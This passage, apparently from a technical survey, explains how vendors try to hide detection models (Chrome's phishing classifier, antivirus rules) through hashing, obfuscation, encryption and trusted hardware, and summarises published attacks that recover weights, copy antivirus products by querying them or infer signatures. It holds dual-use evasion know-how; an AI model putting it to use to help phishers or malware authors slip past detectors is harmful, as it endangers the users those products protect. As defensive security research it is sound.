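Hashing therefore works well for whole files. A malware author can check whether their own file is on the list, and a researcher can check a whole collection, but nobody can reconstruct an unknown file from its hash. However, changing a single byte changes the hash, so such a rule catches only exact copies. A rule that looks for a word or a web address catches more, but hashing hides these poorly because people can guess them. If the vendor of the toy detector hashed the name of the exempt business partner, anyone with a list of companies could recover it in a millisecond.

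Adding a different random value to each rule before hashing forces the attacker to repeat the search for every rule, but a thousand one-millisecond searches still take only a second. A deliberately slow hash is more effective, since a million guesses at a tenth of a second each take about 28 hours. However, the product would have to compute the same slow hash, so it would need 100 seconds to check a thousand-word page against a single rule.

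### Chrome's phishing filter in 2016

Google used this kind of hashing in the classifier that Chrome runs locally to detect phishing pages. Chromium (2011), the open-source project behind Chrome, had published the model's format, so the hashes were the main protection for its contents. In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), Liang, Su and colleagues described how they recovered most of the model.

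The classifier worked like the toy detector on a larger scale. It had 2,130 rules, each with a weight *W* and usually between one and four features with values *V* between 0 and 1. For each rule it multiplied the weight by the feature values, and it added up the results:

log-odds = Σ *W* × *V*₁ × *V*₂ × …

The logistic function turned the sum into a score, and pages scoring at least 0.5 counted as suspicious. The weights were readable in the running browser's memory, but the features, such as a word in the page or part of its address, appeared only as SHA-256 hashes.

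The researchers recovered 14 of the 1,009 different features directly from the program and had to guess the rest, using lists of web addresses and large collections of text.

| Features the researchers had to guess | Total | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of web addresses | 563 | 426 | 75.7% |
| Words and phrases | 432 | 375 | 86.8% |

Text in seven languages yielded 292 of the words and phrases in 8.8 hours. Trying combinations of letters yielded 281, many of them the same, in about 16 hours. The researchers could read 1,807 rules completely (84.8%) and another 196 in part. They altered 100 real phishing pages using what they had learned, and all 100 got past the filter. One page's score fell from 0.9986 to 0.2784.

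Liang and colleagues considered choosing longer phrases, which would make blind guessing hopeless. But a phishing filter is only useful if its phrases occur in real pages, so an attacker can collect such pages and hash every phrase in them, as the fourth row of the first table above shows. The researchers concluded that closed source code and obfuscation would also only make extraction harder.

### What Chrome does now

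Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, tracked the filter from 2019 to 2023. From September 2020, Google sent the threshold with the model instead of fixing it at 0.5, and it later added a model that judges how a page looks. They found that the local filter detected only 14% of phishing pages. In 2023, Miao, Feng and colleagues reported in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* that the evasion technique from 2016 still worked against the older classifier and that the new image model could also be fooled. Google had hashed the names of the image model's output categories, but Miao and colleagues could infer from the model's outputs that the categories probably stood for frequently imitated companies.

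Users who choose Chrome's enhanced protection also receive a model that turns a page's appearance into a list of numbers, which Chrome compares with stored targets, each with its own threshold (Chromium, 2023). The targets have to be usable numbers because comparing hashes can't show how similar two pages are. Even nearly identical pages have completely different hashes.

Chrome's two local phishing models do not appear to trigger warnings on their own, although Pourmohamad and colleagues state that a high local score is enough. Daniel Rubery, a Chromium developer, explained the process in September 2025 on the project's mailing list, in reply to questions from Hoang Nguyen Dai (2025, *How visual model in client-side detection works?*). He said that the local models use little compute and are meant to catch as many suspicious pages as possible, and that Google's Safe Browsing servers make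 the decision with information that the browser doesn't have. Liang and colleagues had described a similar division of work in 2016.

Google extended this design in May 2025 to scams by criminals posing as technical support. A language model on the user's machine examines suspicious pages and extracts signals such as the page's apparent purpose, and Safe Browsing then gives the final verdict (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025, *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*). Google runs the model locally partly because the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, often too short a time for Google's crawlers to find it. Chrome sends the model's signals only for users who have chosen enhanced protection. With standard protection, Chrome may still send the full address of a page that fails the local phishing check (Google, *How Chrome Safe Browsing keeps your browsing data private*).

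Someone who extracts the local models today therefore learns how to keep a page from being sent to the servers, but not how the servers would judge it. This still helps a phisher, because a page that scores low locally skips the server check, although Google may find it by other means.

### Disguising the model itself

Most detection models add up evidence or compare quantities, so hashing cannot hide them. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe several other ways, from research on phone apps, to make a model hard to copy or read.

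MMGuard (2021) ties a model to its app. The developer adds an extra input that takes information derived from the owner's signature, so the model works properly in the original app but not in others. This helps against a competitor who copies the model file. It would probably not stop an attacker who runs the model inside the original app, as DeMistify does, because the app supplies the right signature itself.

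ModelObfuscator (2023) changes how a model is represented without changing its answers. It renames the model's parts, moves the weights from the model file into program code, and disguises the network's structure, so standard tools can no longer interpret the file. This also makes the app larger. Unusual formats had done little to stop DeMistify, which used the app itself to read the model. Running the model also reveals what its disguised parts, or operators, do, because each one turns certain inputs into certain outputs. DynaMO (2024) includes a tool that observes these intermediate results and predicts each operator's type.

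*DynaMO* also proposes a defence that makes intermediate results misleading. It applies a linear transformation to one operator's weights and has another operator reverse the effect later. In the toy detector, the vendor could ship the weights 6 and 3 and the constant −9, three times the real values, and divide the sum by 3 elsewhere in the program. For the file with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the first step would give 12 + 3 − 9 = 6, and the later step would restore the correct log-odds of 2. Someone who copied only the first step would get the wrong weights.

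*DynaMO* reports a very slight loss of performance and overheads similar to ModelObfuscator's in tests that added 20 extra layers. Transforming a few weights and reversing the effect takes little computation compared with running a whole network. But the obfuscation preserves the model's behaviour exactly, so an attacker who copies the complete chain has a working detector even if its weights remain obfuscated.

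CustomDLCoder, the "model-less" approach, turns the model into ordinary program code, so there is no separate model file to copy, and tools that search memory for known model formats find nothing. The model's parameters are still in the code, though. A toy detector compiled this way becomes a few instructions that multiply *a* by 2, add *b*, subtract 3 and compare the result with zero. Decision trees, which many malware classifiers use, become long chains of comparisons that are tedious to read but simple to follow.

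A tool called REDLC uses machine learning to turn a neural network's compiled code back into a working model, and it achieved the 99% recovery rate mentioned earlier. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that attacks designed with the recovered models reduced the originals' accuracy by 89% on average. REDLC worked on code from TVM, a widely used compiler, not on CustomDLCoder's output, and a security vendor's own design might be harder to recognise than a common network.

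Updating a compiled model means shipping new program code that runs inside the security product, whereas a new model file is data that the existing program reads. The vendor has to build the compiled model for every type of processor its customers use and test it as carefully as any other code.

### Calculating with encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption comes closest to letting an endpoint use a model without being able to read it. Its simplest forms let anyone without the key add encrypted numbers or multiply an encrypted number by a known one.

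The vendor of the toy detector could ship 2, 1 and −3 encrypted. An endpoint that measures *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 doubles the encrypted 2, adds the encrypted 1, and adds the encrypted −3. The result is an encrypted 2, the correct log-odds, but the endpoint cannot tell it from an encrypted −1, so it doesn't know whether to raise an alarm. The key that decrypts the result also decrypts the weights, so the vendor has to keep it, and the endpoint must send the encrypted result to the vendor and wait for an answer.

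A vendor that accepts this dependence could more easily keep the model on its own server and calculate the score there. The one advantage of encrypted weights is that the vendor receives only the score and never sees the file or its features. The drawback is the amount of computation, which is modest for the toy detector's few additions but very high for the comparisons in decision trees and the many layers of a neural network.

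A dishonest customer could send the vendor's server one of the encrypted weights to decrypt in place of a score, so the server should return only whether to raise an alarm, never the decrypted number. Even then, the customer learns a little about the weights from each answer.

In the reverse arrangement, the customer encrypts a file's features with their own key, the vendor's server calculates the score without decrypting them, and the customer decrypts the result. This protects the customer's data, but the model stays on the vendor's server, so the endpoint again needs a connection.

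To work offline, the endpoint would need a program that decrypts only verdicts. That program would have to contain the key, so the vendor would again have to hide a key in software.

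## Running the model in protected hardware

Encryption, lookup tables and disguised weights all leave the detector in memory that the machine's owner can read. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to block that access. Unlike a chip that only holds a hardware-bound key, it can also use the decrypted rules without exposing them.

### What a TEE does

The processor reserves memory for one protected program and blocks everything else, including the operating system and the administrator, from reading it. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a single application this way. Arm's TrustZone, common in phones, splits the system into an ordinary side and a protected side. Newer server processors can protect entire virtual machines.

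Isolation alone doesn't let a vendor verify which program is running in the protected memory, so the processor also computes a hash of the program's code as it loads. This hash, called a measurement, would be different for a copy altered to write out its decrypted rules. The processor then signs the measurement with a key that only genuine chips of that kind have. Anyone who trusts the chip's manufacturer can remotely check this signed statement, called an attestation.

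A vendor can use attestation to decide who gets a key. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, describe the exchange for a machine-learning model:

1. The TEE on the customer's device sends a signed report to the vendor's server.
2. The server checks the report and authorises the TEE to receive the model.
3. The device downloads the encrypted model in the ordinary way.
4. The TEE obtains the decryption key over a secure channel set up during attestation.
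5. The TEE decrypts the model in its own memory.

Apple's key server for Core ML also keeps the key out of the shipped package, but the key's secrecy then depends on the operating system that receives it. With attestation, the server can release the key only to a genuine chip running code that the vendor has approved. A ransomware group with a valid licence would still pass this check, but it could not read the key held on its own machine.

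The vendor has to maintain the list of approved measurements. Each new version of the protected program has a new hash that must be added, and the vendor must remove old versions with known flaws, or an attacker can run one and exploit it. A machine that has to start without a network connection must also store the key, usually in a form that only the same chip and program can decrypt.

### Why whole models rarely run inside

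Protected memory is often small. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, compare the common technologies.

| Technology | What it protects | Typical protected memory |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX, first version | Part of an application | About 128 MB |
| Intel SGX, second version | Part of an application | About 128 MB on PCs, gigabytes on servers |
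| Arm TrustZone | A separate part of the system | 16–64 MB |
| AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX, Arm CCA | A whole virtual machine | Gigabytes |

A single weight matrix from LLaMA-3 8B, a mid-sized open language model, takes up 224 MB in the number format that these protection schemes use. Running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the main processor is also slow, because the TEE can't hand work to the graphics processor (GPU) without exposing the data, and the main processor multiplies matrices much more slowly. Saini and colleagues measured more than 70 milliseconds for one multiplication with that matrix. At that speed, the 32-layer model would take over two seconds to produce each word or word fragment.

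GPUs with their own protected mode would solve both problems, but mature support is largely limited to recent Nvidia server chips, according to Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. On laptops and phones, researchers have therefore looked for ways to use the ordinary GPU without giving it the real weights.

### Partial shielding

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication. In partial shielding, the GPU does the multiplication with disguised weights, and the TEE corrects the result. Suppose a layer has the weights

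W = [[2, 1], [1, 3]]

and receives the input x = (1, 2). The correct output is (2×1 + 1×2, 1×1 + 3×2) = (4, 7).

Before the model leaves the TEE, the vendor's program multiplies the first row by 5 and the second by 0.5. The GPU sees only

W′ = [[10, 5], [0.5, 1.5]]

and calculates (10×1 + 5×2, 0.5×1 + 1.5×2) = (20, 3.5). The TEE knows the two scales, divides by them and gets (4, 7). Many designs also shuffle the rows, so the GPU would return (3.5, 20) and the TEE would put the numbers back in order first.

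The saving in computation is small here but large in a real network. For a layer with 768 rows and 768 columns, the GPU does about 590,000 multiplications and the TEE does 768 divisions. The correction has to take far less computation than the multiplication, or the TEE might as well do the multiplication itself. This limits how thoroughly the designers can disguise the weights.

### How a public model undoes the disguise

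Scaling changes a row's length but not its direction. Scaling the first row from (2, 1) to (10, 5) leaves its first weight twice its second. An attacker can't work out the scale from this row alone, but many companies build their models by training a public model a little further on their own data, which usually changes the weights only slightly.

Suppose the public model had the rows (2.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 3.1). The cosine similarity of two rows is 1 if they point the same way. For the exposed row (10, 5), it is 0.998 with the first public row and 0.68 with the second, so the attacker can match the exposed row to the first public row even if the TEE has shuffled the rows. Dividing (10, 5) by the scale that best fits that public row, about 4.9, gives roughly (2.05, 1.02). This is within about 2% of the secret row and points in exactly the same direction. Unlike the public row, it also includes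 the vendor's own training.

According to Liu and colleagues, the 2025 paper *Game of Arrows* used this idea to break five widely adopted schemes. For a simple detector, an attacker may not need the public model, because scaling all of the toy detector's numbers by the same factor leaves every verdict unchanged.

### ArrowCloak and the August 2026 attack

*Game of Arrows* also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which changes the direction of each row. The TEE picks one secret vector, adds a different multiple of it to each scaled row, and shuffles the rows. In the example, if the secret vector is (3, 4), adding it twice to (10, 5) gives (16, 13), and adding it once to (0.5, 1.5) gives (3.5, 5.5).

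For x = (1, 2), the GPU now returns 42 and 14.5. The TEE calculates one extra product, 3×1 + 4×2 = 11. It subtracts 22 from the first result and 11 from the second to get (20, 3.5), then divides as before. The designers reported that the disguised rows differed from the public ones nearly as much as random rows would.

Liu and colleagues broke the scheme by comparing hundreds of rows. Every row contains some of the same secret vector, so that vector's direction stands out. Their attack, ArrowRevelio, estimates the direction, removes it from both the disguised and the public weights, and matches what remains. It then estimates each row's scale and reconstructs the secret weights. The two-column example is too small for this attack because removing one direction leaves only one, but a layer with 768 columns still has 767.

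In tests on six combinations of model and task, using ArrowCloak's released code, the attack correctly matched between 99.92% and 100% of the hidden rows or columns. The three reconstructed classification models gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. The attack on BERT, a language model with 72 protected matrices in its main part, took about 11.5 seconds. It needed no queries to the protected model and did not rely on a flaw in the TEE.

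The attack needed the exact public model the vendor had started from. When Liu and colleagues instead used an independently trained model of the same design, only 0.09% of the matches were right, and the copy's accuracy fell from 91% to 52%, about the same as guessing on that two-way task. An attacker who doesn't know the starting point can try several public models and identify the right one by its much clearer matches.

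ArrowCloak's designers also offered a mathematical argument for its security, writing the attacker's task in the form of a problem called "learning with errors". Cryptographers believe this problem, which involves solving equations that contain small random errors, is very hard. Liu and colleagues object that the argument does not prove ArrowCloak secure, because an easy problem can often be written in the form of a hard one. The designers needed to show that anyone who could undo ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors. *MOSAIC*, a July 2026 preprint, independently found a flaw in the same argument.

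The obvious repair is to use many secret vectors instead of one. Liu and colleagues tested it on BERT.

| Secret vectors | Copy agrees with the original | Correction work in the TEE, compared with doing all the protected multiplications there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

At 512 vectors, the copy is no better than chance, but the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU. The last column counts operations, not time, so real hardware may differ somewhat.

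### MirageNet's decoys

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) disguises convolutional networks, which examine images by sliding small grids of weights, called kernels, across them. It subtracts a secret mixture of shared patterns from each kernel, then sends the GPU the remainders, the patterns and some decoys, all in shuffled order.

With the earlier numbers, let the shared pattern be (2, 4) and its secret proportion 0.5. The method subtracts half the pattern, (1, 2), from both rows, which leaves (1, −1) and (0, 1). For x = (1, 2), the GPU returns −1 and 2 for these masked rows and 10 for the pattern. The TEE adds half of 10 to each row's result and gets (4, 7).

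Zheng and colleagues let attackers try to copy protected image classifiers, and compared the copies' accuracy with that of copies made only by querying the model. Without protection, the attackers' copies were 2.6 times as accurate as the query-only copies. With GroupCover, an earlier defence, they were 1.14 times as accurate, and with the new method 0.56 times. The last figure overstates the protection, because the disguised weights misled the attackers. An attacker who notices this can ignore the weights and match the query-only copies, which brings the ratio back to 1.

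The system processed images at about 71% of the speed of the undefended split between TEE and GPU, compared with 56% for GroupCover. The paper is evidently a draft, because its abstract still has a note beside the headline saving of 16% to fill in the right value. These figures therefore deserve less weight than those from the other papers.

The design may also have ArrowCloak's weakness. The efficient version subtracts the same mixture from every kernel in a layer, so subtracting one remainder from another cancels the mixture. In the example, (1, −1) − (0, 1) = (1, −2), which is also the difference between the secret rows. Shuffling and decoys would hinder an attacker. Zheng and colleagues don't test such an attack, so the weakness is an inference from the design.

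### Noise used more than once

Some designs also hide the input from the GPU, because an attacker who compares what enters the TEE with what leaves it can work out how the TEE shuffled the numbers. The TEE adds random noise to the input and later subtracts the noise's effect from the GPU's result. For example, if the input is (1, 2) and the noise is (7, −3), the GPU receives (8, −1) and multiplies it by W to get (15, 5). The TEE then subtracts W × (7, −3) = (11, −2), leaving (4, 7), which is W × (1, 2).

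To find the noise's effect, the TEE has to multiply by W, which is the work the design was meant to avoid. Designers can instead prepare about ten noise vectors and their effects in advance, then mix them in new random proportions for each input. For LLaMA-3 8B, Saini and colleagues calculate that this cuts the memory needed per layer from 224 MB to 0.7 MB and the time from 70 to 0.23 milliseconds.

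The mixtures look random but are not random enough to hide the input fully. If the only prepared vector is (7, −3), the noise is always a multiple of it, so three times its first number plus seven times its second is always zero. The same sum therefore gives 24 − 7 = 17 for the hidden input (8, −1) and 3 + 14 = 17 for the real input (1, 2). Noise mixed from ten prepared vectors can hide very little in a layer with 14,336 dimensions.

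The machine's owner can choose the inputs, and an input of zeros reveals the noise by itself. Saini and colleagues found that the attack always failed until they had collected as many noise samples as there were prepared vectors, and then always succeeded. Recovering one layer's secrets took about 101 minutes for a model with 405 billion parameters and about 6.2 minutes for LLaMA-3 8B, so all 32 layers of the smaller model would take a little over three hours. Unlike the attack on ArrowCloak, this one needs no public model.

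Saini and colleagues attacked their own simulation of TransLinkGuard, a scheme for language models, which they count among the designs that would need prepared noise to run fast enough. A version that used fresh noise would not have this flaw, but it would be slow. In their test on a server with a real TEE, the first word of an answer took 187 seconds with fresh noise and 3.6 seconds with prepared noise. Using more prepared vectors, or a random selection of them each time, slowed the attack but did not stop it.

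The same shortcut affects integrity. Two other schemes, Soter and TSQP, mix test inputs with known outputs into the GPU's work so that the TEE can detect tampering with the results. They build these inputs from ten prepared vectors, and Saini and colleagues showed in simulation that an attacker can learn to recognise them, return correct outputs for them and falsify everything else. An intruder on a victim's machine might use this to lower a detector's scores for malicious files without the TEE detecting it, though nobody tested the attack on a detector.

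### Amulet: disguising the whole model at once

The schemes above send data in and out of the TEE at nearly every layer. Amulet does so only twice, once to disguise the input and once to restore the output. In between, the GPU runs the whole network on disguised numbers.

Its disguise mixes rows and columns with one another instead of scaling them. In the example, the TEE might replace x = (1, 2) with (1 + 2, 2) = (3, 2) and adjust the columns of W to match, giving [[2, −1], [1, 2]]. It then adds the first row to the second, giving [[2, −1], [3, 1]]. The GPU receives only this matrix and (3, 2), and returns (6 − 2, 9 + 2) = (4, 11). The TEE subtracts the first number from the second to get (4, 7). The exposed rows need not resemble the original rows. Steps other than multiplications need more complicated treatment, which accounts for most of the extra work.

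Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on a laptop with a tenth-generation Intel processor and a consumer GPU. The disguised models took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as the unprotected models on the same GPU, but were eight to nine times faster than running everything inside the TEE. They made the same predictions but needed more disk space. The image model ResNet-18 grew from 43 to 56 MB, and ResNet-50 from 90 to 266 MB.

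Amulet avoids reused noise by preparing fresh random material for every input while the machine is idle. The preparation took 0.006 seconds per input for ResNet-18 and 0.7 seconds for BERT. A detector that scored 10,000 files a day would need about a minute of preparation a day with a model like ResNet-18 and nearly two hours with one like BERT. That may be acceptable on a desktop, but less so on a laptop running on battery.

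Mao and colleagues offer a proof that the exposed numbers reveal nothing about the weights. Read literally, this is slightly too strong, because a layer made entirely of zeros would still be all zeros after mixing. That exception hardly matters for real layers, but ArrowCloak also came with a mathematical argument, and outsiders found a gap in it about a year later. Amulet's own experiments show that the disguised weights no longer resemble the originals statistically, which rules out the direction attack but not untried kinds of attack.

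### What the TEE itself may leak

Real TEEs leak information indirectly, through side channels, but these four papers all treat the TEE as sealed. *Amulet* acknowledges recent side-channel attacks and says its method can be combined with existing countermeasures, such as randomising the TEE's memory accesses. Tsiatsikas and colleagues also note that numerous studies have found ways around the TEE's isolation.

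*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) lists ways to recover weights by disturbing memory or watching traffic between the processor, memory and GPU. These attacks generally take more skill than reading an ordinary program's memory, but the owner of a test machine has physical access and as much time as they like.

The paper also finds that changing the secret disguise more often can make a model easier to extract, probably because the attacker sees another version of the same weights each time. Zheng and colleagues instead recommend refreshing the shuffle regularly. The disagreement matters to security vendors because they update often. If each update contains nearly the same model under a new disguise, an attacker who saves them all may be able to combine them. No one has tried this with a detector.

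### How well this suits a detection product

The experiments in these papers all use neural networks for images or language. None tests a malware classifier, a set of behavioural rules or a complete security product, so what follows is extrapolation.

The attack on ArrowCloak should work less well on most malware classifiers, because vendors tend to train them from scratch on their own features and there is no public parent model. It is a more serious threat to detectors built on public models, such as one that classifies web pages by their appearance. An old version of the vendor's own model could also serve as the parent, so someone who extracted it from a machine without a TEE might use it to undo the disguise on later versions.

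Many detectors are small enough to run entirely inside the TEE, without partial shielding. A model with 1,000 decision trees of 127 nodes each, at 16 bytes per node, takes up about 2 MB, and Cortex's encrypted behavioural rules came to 1.3 MB. Either would fit even in 16 MB of TrustZone memory, with some room for the code that uses it, and a tree model runs quickly without a GPU. No disguised weights would have to leave the TEE, so the attacks on them would not apply, but the model would still answer every query from the device's owner.

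The features would probably still come from outside the TEE, because an SGX program can't open files or watch other programs by itself. Ordinary code has to collect the data, so an attacker would see *a* and *b* go into the toy detector and an alarm come out, but not the weights 2 and 1. The vendor could move the extractor inside as well and pass it whole files, but the TEE would then run complicated code on files written by criminals, and a bug in that code could expose everything the TEE protects.

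Behavioural rules are harder to move into a TEE because they need a constant stream of events. If a busy machine produced 10,000 events a second and each trip into the TEE took ten microseconds, the trips alone would use 10% of one processor core. The vendor could send events in batches, but a rule meant to stop a program before it does damage can't wait long for a batch to fill.

Tree models also have a side-channel problem. The operating system can often observe which parts of its memory an SGX program accesses, though not what they contain, and a decision tree accesses different parts depending on its input. An attacker who runs many files through the detector could therefore learn the shape of the trees. The program can prevent this by evaluating every branch for every input, which takes 1,023 comparisons instead of ten for a full tree ten levels deep.

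A TEE also doesn't ensure that the rest of the product uses the detector. Code outside the TEE has to call the detector and act on its result, and an intruder who controls the victim's machine can stop that code from doing either.

The customers' hardware may be the greatest obstacle. A security vendor has to support old office PCs, phones, rented servers and virtual machines, and not all of them have a usable TEE. Intel has left SGX out of its newer laptop and desktop processors, so Amulet's test machine belongs to a discontinued line. If the vendor sends the same rules in ordinary encrypted form to customers without a TEE, an attacker will extract them from one of those machines.

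The vendor can avoid this by sending the most sensitive content, such as a filter for an unpatched flaw, only to machines that pass attestation. Customers with older hardware would then go without that protection until the patch came out, and they are often the last to install patches.

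## Copying a detector by querying it

Protected hardware can hide a detector's weights, but the detector still has to return a verdict on every file its owner scans. Someone who collects enough verdicts can train a second detector to reproduce them, without finding a key or decrypting anything. Researchers call this model extraction, or functional extraction when the copy matches the original's behaviour but not its parameters.

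Much of the research concerns models on company servers, where the company can charge for each query, log it and block customers who send too many. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, points out that an attacker with a finished copy is free of these controls. A detector on a laptop lacks them from the start, since the laptop's owner can disconnect it and scan as many files as they like without the vendor receiving any record.

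How closely an attacker needs to copy a detector depends on their aim. Exact recovery yields the vendor's own parameters, such as the 2, 1 and −3 of the toy detector. Close imitation yields a model that differs internally but agrees with the product on nearly all files, which may be enough for a rival who wants a working detector or a criminal who wants something to test malware against. Signature inference finds which bytes of a known malicious file trigger the alarm, one file at a time.

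### Solving for the weights

Suppose the toy detector reports its probability *p* for any values of *a* and *b*. The attacker tries three inputs and undoes the logistic function with

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

| Input (*a*, *b*) | Reported probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.047 | −3 |
| (1, 0) | 0.269 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 |

When both features are zero, the log-odds equal the constant, so the constant is −3. Raising *a* from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the log-odds and raising *b* from 0 to 1 adds 1, so their weights are 2 and 1. Three queries are enough to recover the whole model. Because the probabilities are rounded to three decimals, the calculation gives weights of 2.01 and 1.01 and a constant of −3.01. More decimals would bring these values closer to the true ones.

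The method works for any logistic model. A model with *d* features has *d* unknown weights and one unknown constant, and each query gives one linear equation, so *d* + 1 random inputs almost always suffice. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tested this on commercial prediction services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, then extracted them through the interface available to any paying user.

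| Service and model | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, logistic model of handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon, logistic model of census data | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML, decision tree on credit risk | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML, decision tree on a steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

All four copies gave the same answers as the originals on every input tested. Google charged at least $0.50 per thousand such queries at the time, so even the longest extraction would have cost about $2 at that rate.

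An antivirus customer submits files rather than feature values such as *a* and *b*. Tramèr and colleagues call these indirect queries. They are harder to use because the attacker must know how the product turns a file into features, or find files with suitable features. But an endpoint product includes the feature extractor, so the customer can study it or send feature values directly to the model. Even if the model runs in a trusted execution environment, the customer can still choose the feature values if ordinary code outside that environment calculates them.

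### Trees, neural networks and bare verdicts

Equation-solving does not work on decision trees because a tree's score does not change smoothly with its inputs. Suppose a tree first checks whether *a* exceeds 1.2 and, if so, whether *b* exceeds 0.7. It has three possible endings, with scores of, say, 0.08, 0.41 and 0.93. Files that reach the same ending get the same score, so the scores give no equations to solve, but they do reveal which ending each file reached. Tramèr and colleagues used the scores to identify paths through the tree, and searched for the input values at which the path changed. Both BigML models were single trees, but malware classifiers commonly add up the scores of many trees, which makes the paths harder to tell apart.

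With 100 features, a logistic model has 101 parameters, while a small neural network with one hidden layer of 50 units has 5,101. Each answer still gives at most one equation. The equations are also nonlinear, so the attacker has to fit the parameters numerically. The copy may behave like the original but have different weights because, for example, reordering the 50 units doesn't change any answer.

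A vendor can also withhold the score and return only the verdict. An attacker can then search for the points where the toy detector's alarm starts. With *b* at 0, the alarm starts when *a* passes 1.5; with *a* at 0, it starts when *b* passes 3. If the attacker knows that each point lies between 0 and 4, halving the interval nine times locates it to within 0.01. Eighteen queries are therefore enough to estimate the line 2*a* + *b* = 3, compared with three when the scores are visible. The attacker still can't learn the scale of the weights, however many verdicts they collect.

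Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. With verdicts alone, their copies matched the originals on more than 99% of the input space for several kinds of model, but some needed up to 100 times as many queries. The extra queries might deter someone using a paid service, but on a local scanner they take only computing time.

### Imitating antivirus products

A commercial scanner mixes signatures, heuristics and models, so no single formula describes its verdicts. To copy it, an imitator runs the scanner on a large collection of files, records which ones it flags, and trains a new classifier on the results. The malware comes from public research collections and the harmless files from ordinary software.

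Rigaki and Garcia (2023) imitated malware classifiers and real antivirus products in this way. To waste fewer queries, they used active learning, choosing the next queries based on what the copy had learned so far. In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained Rigaki and Garcia's two best designs against 11 antivirus products that returned only a yes or no. The copies agreed with the products on an average of 94.67% and 94.50% of the test files. Yang and colleagues' own design, which also learned which parts of a malicious file the product's verdict depended on, reached 97.43%.

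Such percentages need a baseline, because two detectors that are both usually right will usually agree. A perfect malware classifier built without knowledge of a product would agree with it exactly as often as the product is right. The figures from Yang and colleagues' test files allow this comparison.

| Product | Product's own accuracy | Agreement of Rigaki and Garcia's best design | Agreement of Yang and colleagues' design |
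|---|---|---|---|
| F-Prot | 66.22% | 94.81% | 97.88% |
| Vba32 | 83.96% | 93.21% | 95.82% |
| Microsoft Defender | 96.67% | 95.30% | 97.29% |
| Average of all 11 | 91.46% | 94.67% | 97.43% |

F-Prot was wrong about a third of the files, and the copies reproduced most of its mistakes, so they had clearly learned F-Prot's particular behaviour. The evidence that copies learned Defender's particular behaviour is much weaker. A perfect classifier would have agreed with Defender 96.67% of the time, and the better copy's agreement was only 0.62 points higher. The high agreement mostly reflects that Defender and the copy both recognise malware well.

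The newer design needed many more queries than a plain imitator, which needs one verdict per file. Yang and colleagues made an average of 66.53 queries for each malicious file, which took 1.91 seconds, and about half of the 200,891 files in the training set were malicious. If those averages hold for each product, the training malware alone required about 6.7 million queries, or 53 hours of scanning. The same queries would have taken 39 days at BigML's half a second per query and cost about $3,300 at Google's old minimum price. The 11 products had no query limits during the subscription period. With more than 30 times as many queries, the share of files on which the copy and the product disagreed fell from about 5.3% to 2.6%.

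Yang and colleagues also checked how quickly a copy goes out of date by comparing their original copies of seven products with newer versions of the software. Average agreement fell from 97.53% to 96.39% after three months and 95.94% after seven. Agreement fell most for Defender, from 97.29% to 95.00%. The comparison reused the original test files, so it shows that vendors rarely change their verdicts on old files, but not how the copies would perform on malware that appeared during those seven months. An imitator would probably have to query the products again to cover that malware.

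The study covered only static detection, which examines a file without running it. Behavioural monitoring and cloud lookups could still catch a file that the copied part misses. Yang and colleagues also concentrated on malware whose detection depended on fewer than 20 places in the file. That was true of 93.26% of the samples they evaluated, but they acknowledge that the choice may favour products with simple detection logic.

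A smaller project came close to these figures using only one verdict per file. For *DAMANI*, a thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Filippi scanned a collection that included 170,926 malicious programs with Microsoft Defender, ClamAV and an ordinary 30-day trial of Avast. She turned each program into a small image, with its bytes as coloured pixels, and trained an image classifier on each product's verdicts. The three copies agreed with their products on 93.48%, 95.16% and 94.17% of the test files.

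Filippi also tested the copies on files that the products had misjudged, where a good general malware classifier ought to disagree with the product. The copies repeated the product's mistake in 84% to 89% of cases. This supports the view that they had learned the products' habits, but nearly all of the mistakes were of one kind, apparently false alarms (1,826 of 1,832 for Defender and all 1,630 for Avast). The test therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a copy also misses the malware that a product misses, which is what an attacker would most like to know.

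### Inferring single signatures

Imitation gives the attacker a model that behaves like the scanner, while signature inference tries to recover individual rules. In *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2017) applied signature inference to ClamAV and four unnamed commercial scanners. They collected 9,969 malicious files that all five detected, altered the files systematically, and recorded which changes stopped each scanner from detecting them.

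ClamAV publishes its signatures, so the researchers could check their results against the real ones. About half of the byte patterns they inferred matched the originals almost perfectly, and three quarters differed by at most 4%. They could not check their results for the commercial products this way. They classified the signatures across all five scanners as follows.

| Scanner | Exact hash of a file or section | Byte pattern | Not recovered |
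|---|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Commercial A | 0% | 92% | 8% |
| Commercial B | 62% | 13% | 25% |
| Commercial C | 63% | 33% | 4% |
| Commercial D | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Average | 54% | 38% | 8% |

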